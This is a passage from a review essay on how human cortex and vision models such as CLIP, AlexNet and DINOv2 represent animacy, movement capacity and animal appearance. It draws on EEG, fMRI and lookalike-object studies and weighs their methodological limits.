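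In EEG recordings, most of the properties explained some of the signal at overlapping times, but their relative strength changed. Unpredictability explained more of it than mobility from 89 to 113 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Animal appearance explained more than aliveness from 209 to 302 milliseconds, and agency explained more than mobility from 261 to 289. Only animal appearance explained any of the signal that the other four properties did not, and it still did so when the regression included AlexNet's first layer.

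Behaviour was quite different. People arranged the pictures in a circular area on a screen by dragging similar things close together, and each of the five properties explained unique variance in the arrangements. Aliveness alone explained about half of the variance that any hypothesis could have explained given the noise in the data (the noise ceiling). People put robot animals near boomerangs, balls and buses, and cars near comets, clouds and dominoes, which suggests that they paid attention to movement without being asked to.

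Brain recordings and behaviour may differ partly because people have different amounts of time to think. Someone arranging pictures can consider each one, whereas someone watching for a paper clip sees each picture for half a second and has no reason to think about it. Brain recordings are also noisier than careful judgements. A vision model that matches human similarity judgements well may therefore match the visual cortex poorly, or the reverse, so a claim that a model is "human-like" should specify whether it matches the judgements or the cortex.

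### Movement beyond aliveness

The second group, Shatek, Robinson and colleagues (2021), also used EEG and still pictures, and included plants and waves to separate the capacity for movement from being alive. In *Capacity for movement is an organisational principle in object representations*, they found that movement capacity explained significant variance in the recordings, both when people classified the pictures and when they only looked at them. The result from passive viewing can't come from people preparing an answer.

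Shatek, Robinson and colleagues (2023) later presented the work at a conference under the same title and reported that movement explained variance that aliveness and other variables, such as real-world size, did not. Movement also influenced which things people judged to be similar. A significant result shows only that the effect is unlikely to be zero, so the effect could still be very small.

In Shatek's thesis, the brain's response first reflected how fast a thing moves and then more abstract qualities, such as how independently it moves. Independent motion is close to agency, which also matched the recordings of Jozwik and colleagues best at a late stage, between about 260 and 315 milliseconds. The two sets of results therefore agree more on timing than on whether movement matters.

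People's answers in the classification task were less orderly. They often classified moving natural things as alive, and often as not moving. For example, someone might say that a wave is alive and doesn't move, although the experiment labeled it as nonliving and moving.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups found that movement explained some of the EEG signal. They disagree about whether it explained anything that other properties could not.

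| | Jozwik and colleagues | Shatek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 128 photographs, mostly borderline cases | Natural and artificial things, some able to move and some not |
| Task during EEG | Watching for a paper clip | Classifying by life or by movement, and passive viewing |
| Measure of movement | One mobility rating | Capacity for movement, including speed and independence |
| Competing properties | Aliveness, animal appearance, agency, unpredictability | Aliveness and others, such as real-world size |
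| Result | No unique variance | Variance beyond aliveness |

The experiments compared movement with different sets of properties, which could by itself produce much of the disagreement. Suppose that the RDMs of five properties each correlate at 0.10 with the brain data and at 0.13 with one another, about the highest correlation between properties that the Jozwik set allows. Movement would then explain about 0.8 per cent of the variance beyond what aliveness alone explains, but only 0.4 per cent beyond what the other four properties explain together. With noisy recordings, the first contribution could easily be significant and the second not, even if the brain responded identically in both experiments.

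Animal appearance is probably the most important alternative explanation. As with a model's layers, a brain response that only separates animals from everything else can look like an effect of movement beyond aliveness, and controlling for size would not remove this apparent effect. This is a real possibility, since animal appearance was the only property that explained unique variance in the EEG data of Jozwik and colleagues. The finding about speed is some evidence against this explanation, because speed also varies among cars, clouds and waves. The clearest check is again to analyse the non-living pictures alone.

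The measure of movement may matter too. If the brain's response follows speed at first and independence of movement later, a single mobility rating will fit neither period well. The choice of pictures could also have weakened the effect, because Jozwik and colleagues included few clear examples of animate and inanimate things.

Classifying pictures by movement probably makes movement more prominent in the brain's response, but the task is not the whole explanation. Shatek and colleagues also found the effect during passive viewing, which is much closer to watching for paper clips.

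### Agency and animal-like features among animals

Thorat and colleagues studied why the response in ventral temporal cortex looks more "animal-like" for some animals than for others.

The researchers trained a classifier on fMRI responses to tell 36 animate pictures from 36 inanimate ones. They then applied it to responses to new pictures and used the distance from the dividing line as a score. Humans and mammals scored highest. Reptiles and insects scored lowest and, on average, fell on the inanimate side.

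The order could reflect how easy it is to recognise each animal as an animal from its appearance, or how much of a mind people think it has. A dolphin and a trout have similar shapes, but people credit the dolphin with much more thought. Thorat and colleagues measured both properties for 40 animals and chose twelve for which the two were nearly unrelated.

The researchers measured ease of recognition in two ways. The first used VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to name objects. A classifier learned to separate animals from other things using the network's final layer, and each animal's score was its distance from the dividing line. In the second, people searched for one picture among fifteen copies of another. People search more slowly when the two pictures look alike, so the search times show how much each animal resembles other animals and how much it resembles objects.

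Thorat and colleagues measured agency by asking sixteen people to rate how much each animal can think and feel. This is broader than acting on one's own goals, but the researchers expect the two to go together.

They compared the orders using Kendall's τ, a correlation based on how many pairs are in the same order in both lists. A τ of 0.30 means the two lists agree on 65 per cent of the pairs. The results from the scans of seventeen people were as follows.

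| Explanation | τ with the brain's order | τ after removing the other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of recognition (both measures) | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Agency | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Both together | 0.37 | – |

The noise ceiling was 0.39, so the two explanations together accounted for nearly everything that could be explained in the data. Other properties could still matter, however, because the ceiling is so low. One person's order agreed only moderately with everyone else's, and a small effect of a third property would be hard to find with so few animals.

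Ease of recognition mattered more towards the back of the ventral temporal cortex and in nearby lateral areas, while agency mattered more towards the front. Jozwik and colleagues also found with fMRI that agency explained more in higher areas. A response to people alone could not produce the agency effect here, because the ordering by agency covered a dozen kinds of animal.

It is less clear whether the front of this region represents anything about minds. Thorat and colleagues found that the final layer of a convolutional network could predict the agency ratings, so the brain may also work out agency from visible features, such as the look of a face. The ratings may partly measure how similar each animal is to a human. The experiment also provides little evidence about the ability to move, since mammals, reptiles and insects can all move.

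### Responses to films

Films show movement directly, and in studies where people watch them, what things do often explains more of the brain's response than what they are. Haxby, Gobbini and Nastase (2020) review these studies in *Naturalistic stimuli reveal a dominant role for agentic action in visual representation* and argue that experiments with still pictures led researchers to underestimate the role of action.

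In the reviewed study most relevant to movement capacity, Huth and colleagues (2012) labelled the contents of films and looked for the main patterns in how the labels predicted brain activity. The largest pattern separated people, animals, vehicles and action words from things that stay still. We would expect vehicles to be grouped with animals if the brain grouped things by movement, whether or not they are alive. But the vehicles in films are usually moving, so the result doesn't show whether a parked car would also be grouped with the animals.

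Nastase, Connolly and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation*, separated the kind of animal from its action. Twelve people watched two-second clips of five groups of animals (primates, hoofed mammals, birds, reptiles and insects), each eating, fighting, running and swimming. The researchers compared an RDM that grouped clips by action with one that grouped them by kind of animal. According to Haxby and colleagues, who were all on that team, action explained 2.5 times as much variance as kind of animal even in ventral temporal cortex, which neuroscientists usually associate with recognising objects. The advantage also held when an action classifier was tested on kinds of animal absent from its training data.

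That is a form of cross-condition generalisation and strong evidence that the response to an action does not depend on one kind of animal. It is weaker evidence that the response is to the action itself. A swimming bird and a swimming reptile are both in water, so the scenery could account for part of the effect.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Action features dominate cortical representation during natural vision*, included scenery and simple visual motion as competing explanations of brain activity. Eighteen people watched about an hour of a nature documentary. The researchers described the film with words for actions, animals and scenes, and tested how well each set predicted activity at thousands of points on the surface of the brain. Action words alone best explained activity at 4,984 points, compared with 475 for animal words and 495 for scene words.

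These counts show how widely each kind of information mattered, not how strongly. Animal words predicted activity better than action words in lateral occipitotemporal cortex and along the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. At 15,239 points, the largest share of the explained variance was common to all three sets of words and visual motion, so the film could not separate their contributions there. People also heard the documentary's narration, so some of the activity that action words predicted may have come from listening.

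For *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* (2026), Han, Chauhan and colleagues recorded brain responses from 23 people watching 90 short clips of everyday human actions. Some of these people also arranged the clips twice, by the purpose of the action and by its social content, and arranged still frames from the clips three times, by the people, the objects and the scene. The two arrangements of actions together explained up to 22 per cent of the variance in the brain's representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs), against 12 per cent for the three arrangements of still frames. The 22 per cent was almost 40 per cent of the variance that any hypothesis could have explained, given the noise in the data.

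Action judgments also predicted responses in ventral temporal cortex better than object judgments did. The comparison was slightly uneven, because people judged actions from moving clips and objects from still frames, while the scanner recorded responses to moving clips. In early visual cortex, the best predictor was motion energy, a measure of simple movement in the image.

All these films show people or animals doing things. *A shared neural code for the physics of actions and object events* extends the comparison to films of events involving only inanimate objects. It reports that human actions and these events share a code in frontal, parietal and posterior temporal cortex. The shared code might reflect similarities in movement, physics or meaning. It could also arise because viewers treat the objects as if they were alive, but this is highly unlikely according to the paper, because the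 objects did not move by themselves.

None of these experiments measures whether something can move, because a film shows what it is doing. A brain that responded strongly to actions would respond very differently to a sleeping cat and a running one, although both can move. Recordings made with still pictures are a closer comparison for a vision model that processes single photographs.

### How the task changes the response to cars

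The brain's response to a category can also depend on what the viewer is doing. Zhang and Gallant (2026), in *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks*, compared five people who watched film clips with six who drove a taxi through a virtual city. They estimated how strongly each point on the surface of the brain responded to each of eleven categories, such as people, vehicles, roads and buildings. The pattern of responses to the categories differed significantly between the two groups across 42 per cent of the cortex.

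To measure how animate the response to each category was, they then averaged the film data into one map for animate things and one for inanimate things, and checked which one each category's map resembled more. The vehicle map resembled the inanimate map when people watched films and the animate map when people drove. The virtual cars had no visible drivers, so the change can't be a response to people inside them.

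Vehicles were the same kind of thing in both settings, and in both they could move but were not alive, so if the task caused the change, something else about them must have mattered. Zhang and Gallant suggest that other cars become agents whose behaviour a driver has to predict. However, roads and traffic signs also shifted towards the animate side, although they are not alive, cannot move and have no goals. They speculate that this measure of animacy may reflect how much a thing can influence what the viewer does. The measure is therefore a poor stand-in for whether something is alive or can move.

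The comparison has serious weaknesses, and Zhang and Gallant call it exploratory. The two groups were different people who saw different images, labelled in different ways. For the films, observers often used words such as "savannah" instead of the label "ground". These words tended to occur with animals, which probably made the ground look animate in the film data. Differences in how often each category appeared did not explain the shifts, but only an experiment with the same people and images in both tasks could show that the task caused them.

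Nastase and colleagues showed the same people the same clips while they attended either to the animals' actions or to the kind of animal, pressing a button when the action or kind repeated. Attending to actions made the brain's responses to different actions easier to tell apart in several regions, including ventral temporal cortex. Attending to the kind of animal made responses to different kinds easier to tell apart in ventral temporal cortex. Attention changed how much each property explained, but action explained more than kind of animal in both conditions.

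A frozen model that takes only an image has no task that could shift its response in this way. Recordings made while people watch for a paper clip or a change in a cross are therefore a reasonable first comparison, because these tasks give people no reason to favour life, category or movement.

### What mobility could mean in early visual cortex

The effect of mobility in early visual cortex is puzzling because the photographs did not move. Neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, each respond to a small part of the image, mostly to features such as edges and contrast. They are unlikely to represent that boats can travel and sofas can't. Three other explanations are more plausible.

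One possible explanation is that pictures of things that can move have something visual in common. Aeroplanes often appear against a plain sky, and waves and smoke have textures that furniture lacks. Jozwik and colleagues found that the animacy properties still had effects after they added AlexNet's first layer to the analysis. But that layer is only a rough model of V1, and any visual difference it misses could be mistaken for an effect of mobility. Testing across nineteen people doesn't rule this out, because an accidental resemblance among the pictures of mobile things would affect everyone in the same way.

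Another possibility is that people see movement in a still picture. Blur, spray and the pose of a running animal all suggest it, and areas that process motion could send signals back to early visual cortex. Moving clips of animals generally don't produce stronger responses in ventral temporal cortex than still frames do, and Haxby and colleagues think this is because the frames already imply most of the action. The same region does respond more to a body's movement than to scrambled movement when movement is the only clue, as with dots that trace a walking body. fMRI is too slow to show whether a response in V1 came directly from the eyes or from other areas a moment later. The EEG results can't show this either, because mobility explained no unique variance at any time.

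Attention is a third possible explanation. Jozwik and colleagues suggest that unpredictable things attract attention early, and things that can move might do the same. Attention can strengthen responses even in V1. Because the researchers used Euclidean distance, a general increase in responses to mobile things would look like a representation of mobility. Repeating the analysis with correlation distance would be a simple check. However, participants had to watch a cross in the centre of the picture and detected 97 per cent of its changes, which limits how far their attention can have wandered.

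An experiment could separate the ability to move from signs of movement by showing pictures of the same things moving and at rest, such as running and sleeping dogs or speeding and parked cars. If early visual cortex responded differently to the two states but similarly to parked cars and houses, it would be responding to signs of movement. Until this is tested, the mobility effect in V1 is a poor target for the deep layers of a vision model, because an early layer that detects only edges and textures might match it just as well.

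## Category, life and animal appearance in networks and cortex

In brain recordings, an object's ability to move has only small and disputed effects. The division between animals and inanimate objects is far easier to find, and it appears in both trained networks and the cortex. Objects made to look like animals show that, despite this resemblance, the division depends on different properties in networks and in the cortex.

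### The split in trained networks

Training on ImageNet labels would be expected to make networks separate animals from other things, because animals make up about 40 per cent of the categories. Networks trained without labels also separate them. In Tangtartharakul and Storrs's networks, the split between animate and inanimate experts recurred across ten copies of each design, with four, eight or sixteen experts.

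Tangtartharakul and Storrs suggest that animacy is the largest source of variation in natural images, so any system that learns to tell pictures apart will pick it up. However, the experts that preferred animate things also preferred irregular, organic textures, and the others preferred geometric, artificial shapes, so the split between experts could reflect texture and outline instead of animacy.

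Training on labels makes broad classes easier to read from a vision model's activations. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares DINOv2 with a label-trained vision transformer of the same design on twelve classes, such as primates, fish, vehicles and furniture. It measures how well each number in the activation vector detects each class. For cats, 26 numbers had an AUROC above 0.70 in DINOv2, compared with 48 in the label-trained model. For primates, the counts were 30 in DINOv2 and 107 in the label-trained model. The best single number detected primates about equally well in both models (0.82 in DINOv2 and 0.81 in the label-trained model), but it detected vehicles better in the label-trained model (0.74 compared with 0.67). The classes are therefore present in the activations without label training, which spreads them over more of the numbers.

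The split usually becomes clearer in deeper layers. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compares the layers of several models and finds the usual progression from low-level features to abstract meaning in all of them. Models trained to classify discard the low-level features in their later layers, while models trained without labels keep them. iGPT, which is trained to predict the next pixel of an image, groups pictures by meaning in its middle layers but loses that grouping towards the end.

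Training without labels can also make category structure appear in earlier layers. Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, trained one small network with labels and one without, then tested both on pairs of categories that were absent from training. The label-free network told the categories apart about 89 per cent of the time at an early layer and 86 per cent at a late one. The label-trained network did worse in its early layers and reached about 90 per cent in the late one. When Kataoka and colleagues clustered the categories by how often the label-free network confused them, the clusters rarely mixed artefacts with natural things. This is close to an animate–inanimate split but differs from it because natural things include plants.

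Verosky and Cheung (2024) ran a more direct test in *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*. They used grey pictures of round and elongated animals and objects, matching the image statistics between animals and objects of the same overall shape. They tested two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet labels and one trained with CLIP's method. Both versions classified 92 to 98 per cent of the pictures correctly. The early layers grouped pictures by shape, and the division between animals and objects appeared towards the end. Animal-selective structure was present from the early layers onwards, while object-selective structure appeared only late.

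When Verosky and Cheung filtered the pictures to leave only coarse or only fine detail, accuracy fell to between 53 and 80 per cent and shape dominated every layer. The networks could separate animals from objects without relying on overall shape or simple image statistics, but only when the pictures contained the full range of detail.

Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, examined single units, the individual numbers in a layer, instead of whole layers. They searched eight ResNet-50 networks trained without labels for units that responded more to faces than to scenes or objects, then checked those units on two more picture sets. In the final stage, 3.6 per cent of units kept this preference across the picture sets. The preference didn't hold up in any units from earlier stages or from an untrained copy of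 the network, so the network's design alone doesn't produce it.

The face units also responded more to animals than to objects, as did the fusiform face area in 32 people whom Janini and Cichy scanned. Both preferences remained when the researchers replaced the pictures with "texforms", unrecognisable versions that keep the texture and coarse form. At least part of the preference for animals, in networks and in cortex, therefore comes from visual features that animals tend to have. Boger and Firestone's anagrams complement texforms because they keep those features nearly constant.

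### A cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug

With ordinary photographs, the split could come from aliveness, animal appearance or the ability to move. In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) separated animal appearance from the other two with nine sets of three pictures. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike that matched the object in size and use, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug.

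A lookalike such as a cow mug belongs with the mug under the object hypothesis and with the cow under the animal hypothesis. Each hypothesis has a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) with 0 for pairs that belong together, and the two matrices differ only on pairs that include a lookalike.

| Pair | Object hypothesis | Animal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Cow and butterfly | 0 | 0 |
| Cow and mug | 1 | 1 |
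| Cow and cow mug | 1 | 0 |
| Mug and cow mug | 0 | 1 |

Over all 351 pairs of the 27 pictures, the two RDMs correlate at only 0.07. Without the lookalikes they would be identical.

Bracci and colleagues analysed fMRI data from sixteen people who saw each picture 48 times. In the posterior part of ventral occipitotemporal cortex, responses matched the animal hypothesis but not the object hypothesis. In the anterior part, they matched both hypotheses, but the animal hypothesis more closely. Responses in early visual cortex matched neither, so simple visual features are unlikely to explain the result.

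The ventral cortex grouped lookalikes with animals whichever task people were doing. In half the runs, they answered whether the picture showed a living animal, so they had to group the cow mug with the ordinary mug. In the other half, they answered whether it looked like an animal.

The anterior region distinguished lookalikes from real animals, though less well than it distinguished either from ordinary objects. Its responses also reflected which animal a lookalike resembled more than which object it was. For example, its response to a duck-shaped kettle was similar to that to a duck, but no more similar to that to an ordinary kettle than to those to other objects. Yet, compared pixel by pixel, each lookalike resembled its matching object and not its matching animal.

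Bracci and colleagues then put the same pictures through VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels. They also asked people to arrange the pictures by similarity. The table gives correlations with the two hypotheses, using each network's last layer.

| | Object hypothesis | Animal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| People's arrangements | 0.66 | 0.41 |

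The networks grouped lookalikes with objects, whereas the ventral cortex grouped them with animals. Every layer matched the object hypothesis better than the animal hypothesis. The match to the animal hypothesis rose to about 0.20 shortly before the end of each network and then fell back to zero. People's arrangements resembled the networks more than the cortex, although they also reflected appearance.

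These pictures can't show whether the networks represent aliveness, because every living thing in the set is an animal that can move, and nothing else in it is alive or can move. A network could therefore fit the object hypothesis by representing whether things are alive, by representing whether they can move, or merely by recognising mugs. Bracci and colleagues favour something like the last explanation, suggesting that the networks are so good at identifying a cow mug as a mug because they were trained on a large number of categories.

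### Training a network to group lookalikes with animals

In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) looked for the conditions under which a network would group lookalikes as the cortex does. They fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, retraining only its last two layers.

The new task had two possible answers. In one version, animals and lookalikes, in equal numbers, shared one answer, and ordinary objects had the other. In the second version, lookalikes shared an answer with ordinary objects. The researchers then tested each network on 99 new pictures, 33 of each kind, and compared the RDM of its output layer with the two hypotheses. They also compared the networks with the brain data from Bracci and colleagues, using the 27 pictures from that study.

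| AlexNet | Object hypothesis | Animal hypothesis | Match to anterior ventral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet only | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, lookalikes count as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, lookalikes count as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

Training the network to classify lookalikes as animals reversed its grouping and more than doubled its match to the anterior region. The three networks matched the posterior region about equally well, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.08. Duyck and colleagues found similar results with VGG, and similar but smaller effects in AlexNet's second-to-last layer.

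The result is less surprising given that the fine-tuned output layer has only two numbers per picture. The correlation between two pairs of numbers is always +1 or −1, so the correlation distance between any two pictures is either 0 or 2, and the RDM shows only whether the network gave them the same answer. If the network learned the task well, this RDM is nearly identical to the animal model, which Bracci and colleagues had already shown fits the anterior region best.

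The distances also give a rough estimate of how many lookalikes the network grouped with animals and how many with objects. After training with lookalikes as animals, the average lookalike was 0.53 from the animals and 1.47 from the objects, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between pictures. If the network classified the ordinary animals and objects correctly, it put about 0.53 / (0.53 + 1.47), or a quarter, of the lookalikes with the objects. The training therefore carried over to most new lookalikes, which is evidence that a network can learn the grouping and extend it to unfamiliar pictures. This doesn't show that the network reaches the grouping the way the cortex does, and a correlation of 0.18 with the brain data corresponds to only about 3 per cent of the variance.

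### Explanations that don't involve lookalikes

Human vision differs from AlexNet in many ways, and any of these differences might lead the cortex to group lookalikes with animals. Duyck and colleagues therefore tested networks that each had one human-like property but no special training on lookalikes.

| Change to the network | Object hypothesis | Animal hypothesis | Match to anterior ventral cortex |
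|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on animals against objects | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned on faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Trained to rely on shape | 0.52 | 0.07 | below 0.18 |
| Trained on everyday categories | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Feedback connections added | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Trained on images and captions (CLIP) | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The first explanation for the mismatch was that training on ImageNet emphasizes narrow categories, such as dog breeds, over the broad division between animals and objects. Fine-tuning the network on that division, with no lookalikes in the training images, made the mismatch worse. The average distance from lookalikes to animals rose from 1.18 to 1.62, and the distance to ordinary objects fell from 0.77 to 0.38. By the same rough count as before, the network grouped about four in five lookalikes with the objects.

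This network shows most clearly that separating animals from objects is not enough to match the cortex. It classified 93 per cent of ordinary validation pictures correctly, yet it matched the anterior region hardly better than the AlexNet it started from (0.09 against 0.08). A probe for animals could also do well on ordinary pictures by detecting animal appearance, and only a test on lookalikes can show whether it does.

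Sensitivity to faces and bodies was another possible explanation for the cortical grouping, because the cortex has regions that respond strongly to them and ImageNet has no categories for them. Duyck and colleagues fine-tuned a network to sort pictures into faces, bodies and objects, using both human and animal faces and bodies. This training also moved lookalikes, such as mugs and slippers with faces, closer to ordinary objects. Either sensitivity to faces doesn't produce the cortical grouping, or the lookalikes' faces are too unlike the real faces in the training set for the network to treat them as faces.

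Networks often rely on texture where people rely on shape. A lookalike such as a cow-shaped ceramic mug has the texture of an object but the outline of an animal. Duyck and colleagues tested an AlexNet trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer predicts the category. This training raises the share of AlexNet's decisions that follow shape from about 43 to 73 per cent. It barely changed the average distance between lookalikes and animals, which was 1.17, compared with 1.18 in the ordinary network.

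The next network was trained on Ecoset, an image set with 565 categories chosen to reflect what matters in people's daily lives. It still grouped lookalikes with objects, and it matched the anterior region significantly worse than the ImageNet version did.

Adding feedback connections to AlexNet did no better. The cortex has many connections from later areas back to earlier ones, while AlexNet processes a picture in a single forward pass. Duyck and colleagues added feedback layers trained to reconstruct the activity of earlier layers and ran the network for five steps, but its RDM barely changed. They point out that this fits EEG evidence that the cortex groups lookalikes with animals early in its response. If feedback caused the grouping, we would expect it to appear later.

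CLIP was the only network in this series to move away from the object hypothesis. It matched both hypotheses about equally, and lookalikes were on average 1.02 from animals and 1.02 from objects. These distances could mean that lookalikes lie halfway between animals and objects, in which case animals and objects would be about twice as far from each other as from the lookalikes. They could also mean that lookalikes form a third group, with all three distances about equal.

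Duyck and colleagues also tried a captioning program built on CLIP, and its captions suggest that information about both the animal and the object is present. The program captioned the cow mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it. For seven of the nine lookalikes from the earlier study, the caption included both an animal and an object, though sometimes wrongly, as with a large owl sitting on a table. Even so, CLIP matched the anterior region no better than the original AlexNet did.

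Duyck and colleagues conclude from these failures that the cortical grouping probably comes from experience with lookalikes. Infants constantly encounter cuddly toys and animal-shaped rattles, often before they see the real animals. They accept that evolution could have had the same effect, since mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than missing a predator.

The argument by elimination has gaps. Each network tested only one property, so a combination such as shape, feedback and captions might succeed where each fails alone. The comparison was also uneven, because only the favoured explanation was tested with training pictures that indicated how to group lookalikes. A fairer test would train several label-free networks on collections with different numbers of lookalikes, without such cues. If experience alone is enough, networks trained on more lookalikes should place them closer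 to animals.

### How far the result extends

Both studies used few pictures. The comparison with the brain used nine animals, nine objects and nine lookalikes. The significance tests on the cortex accounted for variation between people but not between pictures, so another nine lookalikes might give a different result. Both studies also covered only the ventral cortex, and their findings may not apply to the lateral cortex, which organises objects differently according to *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* (2025).

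Most of the networks also had old designs, dating from 2012 to 2014. Neither study tested DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, which came out later. Duyck and colleagues did report that three further networks failed to group lookalikes with animals. One was trained to recognise faces, one to recognise actions in video, and one without labels.

The broadest check comes from a competition in which Brain-Score (2024), a platform that tests vision models against brain recordings and behaviour, offered prizes for tests on which models match the primate visual system least. Duyck and colleagues entered the lookalike test and took second place. They report that the Brain-Score team ran it on a diverse collection of models, which consistently grouped lookalikes with objects, so the problem was not confined to AlexNet. But the competition took place in 2024, and CLIP's intermediate result suggests that newer models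 trained on captions might not fail in the same way. Repeating the test on them would be easy, since it needs only 99 pictures and no new brain scans.

Whole-layer comparisons may also understate what networks represent. The face units that Janini and Cichy found responded more to illusory faces, such as everyday objects that happen to look like faces, than to matching objects that don't, as did the fusiform face area. Because these units made up less than 4 per cent of the layer, an RDM computed from the whole layer could easily fail to show their preference. A network might therefore group a cow mug with other mugs overall while some of its units respond to the cow's face.

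The same units responded to simplified faces in a much less human-like way. The fusiform face area responded more to cartoon faces and to isolated eyes than to objects. The network units responded more to cartoon faces than to objects in only one of the eight networks, and more to objects in four. They responded more to isolated eyes than to objects in four networks, and more to objects in three. Lookalikes often have simplified faces with painted or moulded eyes, so this weakness could be one reason networks fail to group them with animals.

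In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) found that training on faces can change how a network represents illusory faces. They used five versions of VGG-16, each trained on a different combination of tasks, such as naming objects, identifying individual people or detecting that a face is present. They compared the networks with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of 22 people who looked at 32 real faces, 32 illusory faces and 32 matching objects. Only the network trained both to identify people and to name objects relied on features such as eyes when it classified illusory faces as faces.

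The networks trained to name objects matched the brain data best overall, with peak correlations of 0.13 to 0.14, against 0.07 to 0.08 for the others. Adding face identification didn't improve the overall match. It increased the part that came from illusory faces resembling real ones, but that part was only about 0.2 per cent of the variance.

The brain data for illusory faces were less one-sided than the results for lookalike animals. Brain responses to illusory faces were most similar to those for real faces about 165 milliseconds after the picture appeared, with a correlation of 0.08. Their similarity to responses for ordinary objects peaked later, at 255 milliseconds, and was stronger, at 0.20. The responses therefore briefly resembled those to faces, then reflected what the things really were. MEG picks up signals from much of the brain, and fMRI is too slow to separate the two stages,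 so the methods could produce different results even for the same pictures.

Recordings from individual neurons offer a clue to what makes something look like an animal to the cortex. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) found that face-selective cells in macaques respond to illusory faces mainly because of parts that resemble eyes, even when the parts are not arranged like a face, whereas people's impressions of a face depended mostly on the whole arrangement. Bracci and colleagues suggest that the ventral cortex may treat insects as less animal-like than dogs because insects' faces are less prominent. *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space* (2025) lends this some support, reporting that selectivity for faces and bodies lines up in time with the taxonomy of animals but not with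 animacy.

If the human ventral cortex relies on eye-like parts in the same way, it may group a cow mug with a cow largely because both have eyes. Researchers could test this by editing the eyes out of the lookalike pictures and repeating the comparison in people and networks. If the cortex then grouped the cow mug with an ordinary mug, a model would need to respond to eyes, rather than to life or overall animal shape, to match the cortex.

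## Movement and action in networks and cortex

Lookalikes separate animal appearance from aliveness, but they can't isolate movement capacity. Pictures of things like trees and waves can, and researchers have shown such pictures to people. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have used them to separate category, aliveness and movement capacity inside one vision model, though some come close.

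### CLIP on pictures rated for mobility

In the closest study, Jozwik, Cichy and Kriegeskorte ran a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on the 128 photographs that an algorithm had chosen to reduce the correlations among mobility and four other animacy properties. They compared the model with EEG recordings and similarity judgements from the 19 people in the original study, using representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) built from Euclidean distances. They used the CLIP layer that best matched the human data, which was a late one.

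CLIP matched both the similarity judgements and the EEG data about as well as each of the five ratings did. This is a modest result, because the CLIP layer has thousands of values per picture and a rating has only one. When the regression included CLIP and the ratings together, CLIP explained unique variance in the EEG signal from 140 to 196 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and rated animal appearance did so from 239 to 301 milliseconds. Because the rating explained variance that CLIP did not, this version of CLIP probably misses part of what makes something look like an animal to the brain. This fits its failure to group lookalikes clearly with animals.

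We can conclude very little about whether CLIP represents mobility. Jozwik, Cichy and Kriegeskorte compared both CLIP and mobility with the human data, but they don't report a comparison of CLIP with mobility, and we can't calculate that correlation from the other two. For example, if the brain's RDM correlated at 0.20 with CLIP's and at 0.10 with the mobility RDM, the correlation between CLIP and mobility could be anything from about −0.95 to 0.99.

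Mobility explained no unique variance in the EEG recordings even before CLIP was added to the analysis, so the fact that it has no time window of its own doesn't show that CLIP accounts for it. The similarity judgements are a better test, because mobility did explain a part of them that the other four ratings could not. If it still does with CLIP in the regression, CLIP's arrangement of the pictures lacks something that people notice about movement.

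A researcher could do the direct analysis without new recordings by predicting CLIP's RDM, instead of the brain's, from the five rating RDMs and measuring how much mobility adds to the prediction.

### Probes for life and movement in words

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, probed Stable Diffusion for both life and movement. Volunteers had rated 1,000 nouns from 1 to 5 on 229 questions, including "Is it alive?" and "Can it run?". The researchers gave the model each noun as a prompt and trained linear probes to predict the ratings, both from CLIP's text encoder and from the steps that turn the text into a picture.

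The input was the word "bear" rather than a photograph, so the test covers what CLIP's text encoder associates with bears and how much of that appears in the generated picture. The test did not use CLIP's image encoder. The researchers also counted "Can it run?", "Can it fly?", "Can it swim?" and "Can it float?" as animacy questions, so their average for animacy combines being alive with being able to move.

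The lower error for those questions may also result from uneven ratings. Few nouns name things with paws or feathers, so most ratings on such questions will be 1. If 95 per cent of nouns score 1 and the rest score 5, a probe that always predicts the average rating has a typical error of 0.87. If half score 1 and half score 5, the same probe has an error of 2. Comparing errors across questions therefore favours questions with lopsided ratings unless the researcher divides each error by the spread of that question's ratings.

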